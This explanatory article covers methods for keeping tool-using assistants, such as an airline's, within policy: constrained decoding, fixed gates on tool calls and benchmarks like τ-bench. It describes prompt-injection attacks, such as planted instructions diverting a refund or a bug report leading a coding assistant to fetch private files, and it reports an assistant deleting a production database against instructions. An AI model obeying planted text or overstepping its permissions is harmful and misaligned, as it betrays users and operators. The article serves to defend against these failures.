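# Keeping language model assistants that use tools within predictable limits

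## How a language model assistant acts, and why its behaviour varies

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next fragment is, adds one, and repeats. Companies build assistants on such models to answer customers, change bookings, write software and manage files. "Assistant" here means the whole application: the model, the instructions its developer wrote, its tools, and the code that connects them. A tool is an ordinary function that the model can request by name, such as one that cancels a reservation.

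A language model assistant accepts any request that a customer can put into words. This is most of its appeal, but it also makes it hard for developers to predict what the assistant will do. The same complaint may lead to a refund one day and a polite refusal the next. An airline that offers its customers an assistant will usually have a policy, meaning rules about what the assistant may say or do, and the practical problem is making sure the assistant follows it.

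### One request, from message to reply

Suppose a customer writes to an airline's assistant that she can't travel on Friday and wants to cancel.

1. Code around the model assembles one long input: the developer's instructions, the airline's policy, a description of each tool, and the customer's message.
2. The model continues this text. The continuation is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments: here `get_reservation_details`, with the reservation number that the customer gave.
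3. Ordinary code reads the call, runs the function on the airline's database and appends the record to the input.
4. The model continues the longer text. This time the output may be a question for the customer, a refusal, or another call, `cancel_reservation`.
5. If it is the call, the code runs it, and the reservation's status in the database changes to "cancelled".
6. With that result now in its input, the model generates the reply that the customer reads.

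Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write one round of this loop as S → Y → A → O → S′. S is the state (the conversation so far, the tools, the database), Y is the text the model generates, A is the action code parses from Y, O is the result of carrying out A, and S′ is the updated state. The model produces only Y, and only the surrounding code touches the database, so a developer can put a check between A and O without altering the model.

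A web form for the same job might offer a cancel button and a menu of reasons. Its developer can list and test every operation the form can trigger, but a customer whose case doesn't fit the menu is stuck. The developer of an assistant can't list everything it might do. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments can produce about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of 20 fragments. Nearly all of those are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list.

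Flutter's *Mode of interaction*, a page of guidance from Google's app-building toolkit, advises developers to treat a model's output like text a user types into a form, as data that code must check before using. The page also distinguishes an "ask" mode, in which the model has no tools or can only look things up, from an "agent" mode, in which it has tools that change something. Adding such a tool moves an application from "ask" to "agent" mode, while swapping the model or rewriting the prompt doesn't change the mode.

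### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is the most familiar source. The model gives every candidate fragment, or token, a score z, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. The software then draws a token at random with those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a customer-support assistant with four possible next steps, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

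| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| escalate_case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| ask_clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| deny_request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the assistant looks up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and escalates the case straight away in about 20. Real models split tool names into smaller pieces, so the runs diverge at the first piece that differs. An unlucky draw changes the wording in a chatbot, but here it changes the tool call, which changes the result that every later step builds on.

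Behaviour also varies because customers phrase the same request differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which should have the same result. The paper scores an assistant's robustness by dividing its accuracy on paraphrased requests by its accuracy on the originals.

An ambiguous request, unlike a reworded one, has more than one reasonable outcome. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem while building *τ-bench*, a test environment for customer-service assistants. If a task didn't specify the customer's preferred payment method, the simulated customer might answer differently from run to run, leading to different orders. They ran each retail task more than 40 times to find such gaps, but of the 40 failed runs they examined by hand, 4 still stemmed from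 typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions.

The model behind an application also changes. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), a log of changes to the company's developer service, records the launch of Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and, six weeks later, of Opus 4.8, which differs in when it reasons before answering. Developers can postpone an upgrade only until Anthropic retires the old model. It retired Claude Haiku 3 on 20 April, and requests to that model now return an error. Developers therefore have to retest an assistant when they move it to a new model, even if it passed the same tests on the old one.

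### Temperature zero

A developer who wants the same answer every time might set the temperature to zero. The software then takes the highest-scoring token at each step instead of drawing one at random, a method called greedy decoding. The output can still change from run to run, and Anthropic warns in the documentation for its programming library that even a temperature of 0.0 won't make results fully deterministic. Developers can't use the setting on some newer models. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any non-default temperature, and Anthropic tells developers to omit the temperature setting for Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

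The leftover variation comes from arithmetic. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits of a sum. That order varies with the load on the server. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its numerical routines add in a different order for different batch sizes. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had instead blamed graphics processors that run additions in parallel and combine them in whatever order they finish. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab rejected that explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post in the lab's *Connectionism* (September 2025). As Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, relays their argument, a model's usual computation contains no step of that kind.

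A difference in the last digit can change which token is chosen only when two tokens nearly tie for the top score, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined the effect on the probabilities themselves and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where no single continuation dominates. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, besides batch size, the number and version of the graphics processors also change responses, most of all in models that write out long chains of reasoning, where an early difference can grow.

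An assistant resends the whole conversation at every step, so servers usually save the intermediate results for the part they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), which has the measurement closest to the airline case, tested 80 multi-step tool-use tasks with this cache on and off, at temperature zero and with one request at a time to rule out batching effects. With the cache off, repeated runs matched in every token in all ten configurations. Turning it on changed the output in 37.4% of tasks for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits. These figures are for one small model on one serving program, and a changed output isn't necessarily worse. In a companion test on school mathematics, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change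 in accuracy.

A developer who runs the model can make its outputs exactly repeatable, but this slows it down. The Thinking Machines post supplied routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a demonstration in which they produced 1,000 identical outputs from Qwen3-8B. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the slowdown in that post at 61.5% and the average for its own version at 34.35%. Repeatability is well worth having for debugging, but it does little for the airline's main problem, because customers don't send identical requests and a repeatable assistant can still cancel the wrong booking every time.

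### Form, content and effect

A developer may want to limit the form of an output, the content of a reply or the effect of an action, but limiting one does not limit the others.

Form is the structure of the output. For example, a tool call must name a tool that exists and supply a reservation number where the function expects one. A schema is a machine-readable description of such fields and their permitted values. Content is what the customer reads. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice, a failure that can happen without tools. Effect is what changes in the world. Their other examples are failures of this kind. OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

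A tool call can match its schema in every field and still cancel a reservation that should have been kept. The assistant can then report the cancellation accurately and courteously, even though it was a mistake.

### What an instruction in the prompt can and cannot do

Writing a policy into the model's instructions helps. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy text from an airline assistant built on GPT-4o, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. But the text only shifts the scores of possible continuations. The formula above gives every token some probability, however small, so a forbidden call remains possible under sampling, and under greedy decoding it goes through whenever its tokens score highest. The Flutter page gives an example of instructions failing. Its developers asked a model to update a task list as it solved a crossword, but however they prompted it, it kept saving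 up the updates and making them in bursts, so they moved the list into ordinary code.

Whether a forbidden call does damage depends on the tool. In τ-bench, some rules are enforced in the tools' code, which returns an error if, for example, a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. Others, such as the baggage allowance for each membership class, exist only in the policy document. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call a tool policy-permissive if it executes any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids. Their example is a cancellation tool that checks that the reservation exists and then cancels it even if the fare rules forbid it, so the violation can pass without an error message.

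Instructions have another weakness that outsiders can exploit. The policy, the customer's message and the results of earlier tool calls all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. If someone plants a sentence in a document the assistant reads, telling it to send the refund to another account, that sentence enters the same sequence as the airline's rules and may influence the output just as they do. Diverting the assistant from the user's request with instructions hidden in content it reads is called prompt injection.

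### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Much of the evidence on tool-using assistants comes from τ-bench and its successors. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service assistants, released the original in 2024 with a retail and an airline domain. The airline domain has 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks, and the retail domain has 115 tasks. The assistant under test receives the written policy and a set of tools for working with the database.

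A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the assistant never sees. In one retail task, the script describes a woman who wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". Each script is designed so that only one final state of the database is correct under the policy.

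A run succeeds if the final database matches the correct one and the assistant's messages contain any facts the customer needed, such as the amount of a refund. This scoring method is fast and objective, but it doesn't check the steps the assistant took. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant can still get full marks if it processes the return without asking for the confirmation the policy requires.

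*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too. For example, the simulated customer can switch off airplane mode on a mock phone, and the assistant has to get them to do it. Code generates 2,285 tasks by combining small faults, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. Code also scores each run by testing conditions such as whether the phone has service at the end. Success rates fell by around 20 percentage points when an assistant had to guide a customer instead of operating every tool itself.

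The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found errors in 40% of retail conversations and critical errors in 12%. In telecom, the figures were 16% and 6%. According to *SEATauBench* (2026), a version for Southeast Asian languages, later releases have corrected many of the airline and retail tasks, and τ³-bench adds a banking domain and voice. Scores from different releases are therefore not directly comparable.

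### Counting only the tasks that succeed every time

An average success rate hides a distinction that matters a great deal to an operator. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure that exposes it, pass^k: the probability that an assistant succeeds in all k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of programming, asks for at least one success in k attempts and so rises with k, where pass^k falls.) If an assistant attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the unbiased estimate for that task is

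C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The formula is the share of possible picks that contain only successes. With 4 successes in 5 runs and k = 2, there are 10 pairs of runs, 6 of them contain no failure, and the estimate is 0.6.

Suppose assistant A succeeds half the time on each of two tasks, while assistant B always succeeds on one and never on the other. Both have a pass^1 of 50%. But A's pass^5 is 0.5^5, or about 3%, while B's is the average of 100% and 0%, which is 50%. B's operator can find the failing task and hand it to a person. A's operator can't do this, because any run of either task may fail. Real assistants fall in between. Reddy and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, at temperature zero, had a pass^1 of 29.6% and a pass^5 of 8.0% on the τ²-bench airline tasks.

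Errors by the simulated customer may cause some of that drop. If critical errors of this kind spoiled 12% of runs, the rate given above for retail, even a flawless assistant would succeed on five runs in a row only about 53% of the time.

### Ways of setting limits

Instructions alone can't guarantee that a model stays within a limit, so developers add guardrails. The term loosely covers any check outside the main model on the text that enters it, the text it produces or the actions it requests. A check's false negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. If 20 of 1,000 tool calls are harmful, a check that misses 5 of them and blocks 49 of the 980 harmless calls has a false negative rate of 25% and a false positive rate of 5%. Even with a false positive rate of only 5%, about three in four of the calls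 it blocks are harmless.

Developers have four main ways to keep an assistant within predictable limits. They can restrict the model to a limited set of outputs, like the options on a web form. They can write a fixed rule in code for each tool that allows or rejects a proposed call before it runs. They can have a second model read the conversation or the proposed action and judge whether it is acceptable. Or they can require the user to approve a specific action or plan before anything happens.

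## The case for narrowing what the model can express

If an assistant can't produce forbidden outputs, developers don't have to detect them. This argument appeals most to developers of structured-output software and to security researchers who design restrictive assistants. Louf, in *The control layer for AI*, contrasts it with the usual practice of checking the model's output and retrying if it fails. In his view, retries take time and money, and the result is a probabilistic "will not" rather than the "cannot" he wants. For example, if a policy caps refunds at $500, his company, .txt, builds the cap into the software that selects the model's tokens, so the amount can only be a number from 0 to 500. The company sells this software, so it has an interest in the argument.

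Scotti, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Large Language Models via Scripted Interactions*, reach a similar position from software engineering. They write that a formal grammar guarantees at least the structure of the model's output, while examples, reference documents and room to reason only make errors rarer. They admit that this may look like a return to older virtual assistants, which filled in a fixed set of slots, but respond that today's models understand far more of what people type, so users can phrase requests freely even if the system behind the model is rigid.

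### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding generates text while blocking every next token that would break a given schema or grammar. It therefore acts before there is a finished tool call to check. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, made the technique fast. Earlier software already blocked tokens, but it searched the whole vocabulary at every step to find the valid ones, and GPT-2, a small early model, has 50,257 of them. Willard and Louf do most of that work once, before generation starts:

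1. Software compiles the schema into an automaton, a set of states with rules for which character leads from one state to the next.
2. For each state, it lists the tokens that can come next without breaking the pattern.
3. During generation, the model scores every token as usual. The software looks up the list for the current state and sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. This is called masking.
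4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It draws a token.
6. It moves the automaton to the state that this token leads to and goes back to step 3, until the text is complete.

Their example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the software blocks only "A". If the model then produces ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" are allowed next. If it produces "1" instead, every token except "A" is still allowed.

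The lists also have to rule out dead ends. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state "live" if some path from it leads to a valid ending and "dead" if none does. Assistants usually write tool calls in JSON, a text format of named fields and values in which one object can contain another. A finite automaton can't track brackets nested to arbitrary depth, so JSON engines add a stack that records which brackets are still open.

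Willard and Louf's demonstrations also show that an answer in a valid format can still be wrong. When they asked GPT-2 what year Noam Chomsky was born, it produced a rambling answer about 1895 and a place near Paris. When they restricted the answer to four digits starting with 19, it produced 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

### When none of the permitted values is right

Steps 3 and 4 amount to a short formula. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability of a permitted token is

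p′(t) = p(t) / Z

where Z is the sum of p over all permitted tokens. Every other token gets zero.

Suppose the airline's assistant has to fill in an action, and the model's probabilities are 0.85 for a refusal, 0.10 for "cancel" and 0.05 for "change". If the schema permits only the last two, Z is 0.15. The probability of "cancel" rises to 0.10 / 0.15, or 0.67, and that of "change" to 0.33. At temperature zero the assistant cancels every time, and the output doesn't show that the model had given refusal a probability of 0.85.

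Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove an exact version of this condition in *Constrained Decoding*. For a fixed prompt and any fixed earlier reasoning, let y* be the correct answer. If the constraint permits y*, its new probability is its old one divided by the product of the Z values at each step. Each Z is at most 1, so masking never lowers it. If the constraint excludes y*, its new probability is zero. In the airline example, the mask raises the chance of the right answer from 5% to 33% for a customer who needed a change, but lowers it from 85% to zero for a customer whose request the assistant should refuse.

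A schema needs a value for "none of these", and the code behind it needs to handle that value sensibly, such as by handing the conversation to a person. The developer also has to describe the value in the prompt, because the probability the model gave to a refusal in prose won't automatically move to a new label. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) excluded setups that imposed a grammar without mentioning the format in the prompt, because their output was incoherent.

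Lee and colleagues also explain a subtler distortion. A mask checks only whether the next token is legal, so it can't account for how likely the model is to fit the schema later on. Suppose the schema requires an action and then a reason from a fixed list. The model gives "cancel" a probability of 60% and "change" 40%. It then gives the listed reasons a total probability of only 10% after "cancel" and 90% after "change". Both actions are legal, so the mask doesn't change their probabilities, and 60% of the outputs are cancellations. If the developer instead let the model write freely and kept only the outputs that fit the schema, 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or 14%, would be cancellations. Sampling exactly from that second distribution is intractable, but researchers have several ways to approximate it.

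### Coverage and speed

The guarantee is only as good as the engine that enforces it. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected almost 10,000 real schemas and tested six engines. These are the shares of schemas for which the engine accepted the schema and a small Llama model then produced a valid output:

| | Function-call schemas | Medium GitHub schemas | Hard GitHub schemas |
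|---|---|---|---|
| No engine | 90% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% |

Outlines did worse than using no engine on the larger schemas, mainly because it hit the 40-second time limits. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, but every output it produced for those was valid. It evidently supports a small part of the schema language and enforces that part strictly.

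An engine can also accept a schema and then fail to enforce it. On an official test suite covering 45 features of the schema language, XGrammar allowed invalid output at least once for 38 features, and Guidance for one. So a developer who relies on a particular limit, such as a maximum refund, should test that the engine enforces it and run an ordinary validator on the finished output. The project behind Guidance hosts the benchmark, so readers should treat Guidance's first place with some caution. The other engines have also changed since early 2025.

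When an assistant calls a tool, the schema for the call's arguments depends on which tool the model names, and the available tools may differ from one request to the next. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write ordinary text until it produces a tag that names a function, then applies that function's schema until the call is complete. In the developers' own tests, preparing the schemas took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than a second for the previous version, and the whole process ran within 6% of the unconstrained speed.

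With current engines, speed is a minor objection to constrained decoding, though it was once a fair one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) predicted that constrained JSON would at least halve a current server's throughput, but measured a slowdown of 1.05 to 1.27 times on two 8-billion-parameter models.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

The longer-lasting objection is about accuracy. Tam and colleagues started the argument in 2024 with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which found that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter formats hurt reasoning more. Will Kurt replied on .txt's blog that the result came from poor prompts, missing context and badly made schemas. Geng and colleagues then ran three reasoning tasks from this debate with Kurt's prompts. Their Llama model scored slightly higher with constraints than without. On grade-school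 mathematics, for example, it scored 83.8% with constraints and 80.1% without.

Both sides were mixing two possible causes of lost accuracy, the prompt that asks for a format and the decoder that enforces it. Lee and colleagues separated them by running the same prompts with and without the decoder's mask on six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format that showed a significant effect, only three showed it under the mask alone. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format.

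Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, reports a very different number for the same Claude model. On 100 hard competition problems, Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when the prompt demanded JSON, while the stronger Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. The schemas probably explain much of the conflict. Lee and colleagues used simple ones, with fields for reasoning and the answer. Fan's prompt ran to 1,774 characters and asked for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, every step with a verification, and the answer. Much of Haiku's loss came from responses that hit the length limit before finishing. The limit can't explain all of the loss under JSON, because GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, still lost 28 points after Fan removed the limit as a factor.

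Fan's comparison of four ways to get an answer out of GPT-4o-mini is the most relevant to assistants with tools. The model solved 60% of the problems in free text, 51% when the service required valid JSON of any shape, 34% with the long schema, and 10% when forced to answer through a function call. In that last mode, it wrote the arguments without any reasoning first. These are mathematics problems, much harder than most cancellations, but working out whether a fare is refundable after a schedule change also takes several steps, and a developer who forces an immediate tool call prevents the model from working through them first.

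The newest results favor constraints when the prompt and expected format are the same for both methods. Under that condition, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding across their open models. Their results differ from those of Lee and colleagues partly because of scoring. Lee and colleagues search a malformed response for the answer and give credit if they find it, whereas Nguyen and colleagues count the response as wrong. The stricter rule is the realistic one for tool calls, since a malformed call doesn't run.

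All three groups recommend much the same remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and then constrain its answer. A developer can do this in several ways.

- Put a free-text reasoning field first in the schema. The order matters, because a model that has already written its answer can't use reasoning that comes after it.
- Ask for an answer in plain prose and have a second call convert it to the schema. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened 2, but it roughly doubles the number of tokens.
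- Let the model write freely until it produces a marker that switches the constraint on. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests this added fewer than 15 tokens.
- Use a model that writes hidden reasoning before it answers. This gave Lee and colleagues a larger average gain than the second call did, 9.2 points against 6.8, but it significantly worsened 11 combinations.

In Fan's test, reasoning first brought Haiku 4.5 back from 54% to 82%, somewhat short of the 89% it reached in free text.

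A few models perform worse because of the mask itself, and size doesn't predict which. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found that constrained decoding generally helped weaker models but cut the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, a very large model, from 92.5% to 35.0%. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-nano handled constrained JSON well but scored 59 points lower on mathematics under a grammar for XML, another text format, where it filled the answer field with placeholders. A developer should test the exact combination of model, engine and schema before relying on it. After that testing, and if the model has room to reason first, the evidence gives little reason to avoid constrained decoding.

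### Narrowing the arguments, the tools and the replies

Once the format is fixed, the developer can restrict the content. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that a grammar for the particular schema produced more correct outputs than a general JSON grammar, which produced more than no grammar. Nguyen and colleagues got their most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, when the constraint also limited the answer itself, for instance to exactly four letters.

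In the airline's case, the cancellation tool might take a reservation number as free text. The model could then supply a number it had misread, or one that belongs to another passenger. A better interface restricts the choices. After the customer logs in, code fetches her three reservations and builds a schema in which the field accepts only those three numbers or "none of these". Louf describes the same idea for a programming assistant, where a tool that opens files accepts only references that the search tool has returned, so the model can't pass it an invented path. If code can take the customer's identity from the login and calculate the refund from the fare, the tool shouldn't have arguments for them.

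Developers can limit the list of tools in the same way. An assistant that answers questions about baggage doesn't need a cancellation tool, so a developer can leave it out until the customer asks to cancel something. Louf describes a case in which an attacker plants instructions in a public bug report, telling a programming assistant to fetch files from a private repository. If the assistant has no tool that reaches private repositories, it can't carry out the instructions, whether or not anyone recognises them as an attack.

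In the strictest design, the model writes no free text. It picks an action from a list, then picks a reply that a person wrote in advance, with blanks for the date and the amount that code fills in. Such an assistant can't invent a refund policy, but it can still send a customer the wrong reply, and its replies will sound canned when her problem is unusual. In return for this loss of flexibility, security or compliance staff can read the whole list of possible actions, approve it, and see what changed between two releases, which Louf counts as a main advantage. Nobody can review a prompt that way, since the same words may lead to different behaviour in the next model.

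### Fixing the order of steps

A list of permitted actions leaves the model free to take them in a bad order. Developers can fix the order in ordinary code and call the model only for the steps that need language. Scotti and colleagues sketch an assistant that answers questions from a collection of documents:

1. The model decides whether the message contains a question, and may only answer yes or no.
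2. If it does, the model rewrites the question as a search query.
3. Code runs the search.
4. The model judges each document separately as relevant or not, again with yes or no.
5. It writes a free reply from the documents that passed.

Each step sees only the text it needs. A misleading sentence in one document therefore can't affect how the next document is judged, though it can still influence the final reply if its document passes. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) notes that developers have long used explicit states and transitions like these for dialogue systems and robots, and uses them to control when its own assistant searches, breaks up a question or answers. Louf would enforce the order of tool calls through the types of the tools' inputs. His tool for saving finished code accepts only a file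 that comes with a passing test result, so a sequence that skips the tests is invalid.

A fixed workflow suits a business that knows its cases in advance. For more varied requests, the model can write the plan itself, provided it does so before reading anything an outsider might have tampered with. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes several designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. In the most restrictive design, the model translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. In another, the model commits to a list of tool calls at the start, and the results can fill in values in later calls but can't add a call to the list. If the list contains no refund, the airline's assistant won't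 issue one even if it reads a document in which someone has planted "send the refund to this account".

The plan protects the choice of actions better than their contents. A planted sentence may still change a value that a legitimate step uses, such as the address an itinerary is sent to. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that addresses both problems. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts values from it. An interpreter runs the program and records where every value came from, so it can stop a call that would, for example, send a private file to an address found in a stranger's email.

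On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an assistant reads, CaMeL completed fewer of the legitimate tasks than an undefended assistant did. Some requests can't be planned before reading the material they refer to. If a user writes "do the things on the list Anna sent me", the first model has to write a program without knowing what is on the list, and an assistant that took its instructions from Anna's email would be open to the attack that CaMeL exists to prevent. This limitation would affect an operator whose customers often make such requests much more than an airline whose assistant cancels and rebooks flights.

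### Valid calls that break the policy

Louf concedes that an object can fit the schema perfectly and still describe an illegal discount. His $500 cap wouldn't stop the assistant from refunding $300 on a ticket whose fare rules allow no refund. To block that call in the decoder, the software would have to look up the fare and compile a schema for this one customer. A gate, which is a fixed check on the finished call, could apply the same rule.

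When the model's most likely output breaks the rule, a gate rejects the call and can return an error that gives the reason, while a mask makes the model write something else. Suppose the airline owes a customer $620, and the model writes numbers one digit at a time. It writes 6 and then 2, but the mask blocks the 0 because 620 is over the cap, so the customer gets $62. Geng and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case from mathematics, in which a mask blocks the comma in "89,000" and the model ends up writing 890000. Masks are therefore safest on fields with a short list of distinct values. For amounts of money, it is better to let the model write the number without a mask and have code reject it if it is over the cap.

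A call can also follow every rule and still have the wrong content. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, between 79% and 100% of outputs fitted the schema, depending on the model, and with constraints all of them did. The constraints corrected some real errors, such as prices on a receipt that two models had written as text instead of numbers. But on a task that required a web search and an email, the smallest model called only the search, with or without constraints, because the schema allowed a list with a single call. Another model made both calls and supplied every required argument, but wrote only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body of the email.

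Larger models make fewer mistakes of this sort, but a schema has no way to detect them at any size.

Each narrowing also shuts out some legitimate requests. An assistant that can only cancel and rebook can't correct a misspelt name. The τ-bench customer who wants either a return or an exchange, whichever saves her more money, doesn't fit a workflow in which she must first choose between the two. If the assistant can choose a "none of these" value, the operator can measure this loss by counting how often it does so. The operator can also read a sample of those conversations to see which requests the design has shut out and decide which of them to build tools for.

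## The case for checking every action with fixed rules

An operator who doesn't want to shut out unusual requests can let the model generate any tool call and use ordinary code to control which calls run. Security engineers are the main supporters of this approach. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, set it out in a chapter of a 2026 SANS eBook, which AWS's *Agentic security* introduces. They write, "The model is never the control," quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They want a policy engine outside the model to evaluate every tool call and refuse any that no rule permits.

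Engineers at other companies use similar slogans. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* includes "The prompt is not a perimeter", and Oracle's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* includes "an agent never approves its own action". AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* gives the reasoning behind them. An attacker can override a model's instructions with other text, but text sent to the model cannot change a check that runs outside it. AWS benefits when customers accept this argument because it sells a service that runs such checks, but the argument is much older than the service.

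Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles for protecting shared computers. One is complete mediation, where the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Another is least privilege, where every program and user works with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. In one of their first examples, an airline reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, but the airline may not want him to print the passenger list. Their reasons apply whether the clerk is a person or a language model.

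### One permitted call and one forbidden call

Reddy and colleagues define a gate, the fixed check on a proposed tool call, as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, current state) → allow or reject

The function doesn't call a model or change anything in the database, and it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists places to attach such a check in several products, including the programming assistants Cursor and Claude Code. An instruction planted in a document may still lead the model to request a forbidden call, but that request has to pass the same check as any other.

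τ-bench's airline policy permits a cancellation within 24 hours of booking or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, customers can always cancel business class, but they can cancel economy and basic economy only with travel insurance that covers their reason. Nobody can cancel a trip that is already partly flown. A gate for these rules might look like this:

```
function cancellation_gate(tool, args, db):
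    if tool is not "cancel_reservation": return ALLOW
    r = db.find_reservation(args.reservation_id)
    if r is missing:                     return REJECT("no such reservation")
    if any flight in r has departed:     return REJECT("trip partly flown")
    if now - r.created_at <= 24 hours:   return ALLOW
    if airline cancelled a flight in r:  return ALLOW
    if r.cabin is "business":            return ALLOW
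    if r.insurance is "yes":             return ALLOW
    return REJECT("booked " + r.created_at + ", over 24 hours ago; "
                  + r.cabin + "; no insurance; flights not cancelled")
```

In its own ordered list of these checks, *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) gives the benchmark's current time as 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. *ReIn* (2026) reproduces one of the benchmark's reservations, Z7GOZK, a basic economy return trip from Newark to Houston. Olivia Gonzalez booked it with insurance at 19:41 on 13 May, about 43 hours before the benchmark's current time, and both flights leave on 28 May. She is ill and asks to cancel. The cancellation call fails the tests for recent booking, airline cancellation and business class, but it passes the insurance test, so the gate allows it and the tool cancels the trip.

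Now suppose she has no insurance and tells the assistant she booked that morning. If the model makes the same call based on her claim, the gate reads the booking time from the database, finds no rule that permits the cancellation and reaches the last line. The code then skips the tool and gives the model the rejection message in place of the tool's result.

The model can use that message in its next attempt. It might look through her other reservations, find one she made at 9:10 that morning, and ask whether she meant that one. If she says yes, a call with the new number passes the 24-hour test. If she has no other reservation, the assistant should explain why it can't cancel this one. *Sapien* (2026) also returns denials to the model so it can correct itself, instead of asking the user to settle each one. *Agentao* (2026) adds a third outcome, in which the software asks for approval before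 the call runs.

The insurance line in this gate is looser than the written policy. In Barres and colleagues' version of the benchmark, insurance covers illness and bad weather, but the database doesn't record why a customer wants to cancel. The gate therefore allows a cancellation by an insured customer who has changed her mind, and the model still has to check that the reason is covered.

### Why some violations are silent

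The airline's cancellation tool contains none of these checks, so it can carry out cancellations that the policy forbids. A self-enforcing tool applies the policy in its own code. The benchmark's retail cancellation tool, for example, checks that the order is still pending and that the customer's reason is one of the two the shop accepts. If either check fails, the tool returns an error and leaves the order unchanged. The model can read the error and try something else, and the operator can count the errors in the log.

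A policy-permissive tool carries out calls that the policy forbids, so the violations are silent. The log records a successful call, and the assistant may report that the job is done. Because the run isn't marked as a failure, nothing prompts the model or the operator to retry it. If a tool enforces one rule but not another, only the unenforced rule can be broken silently.

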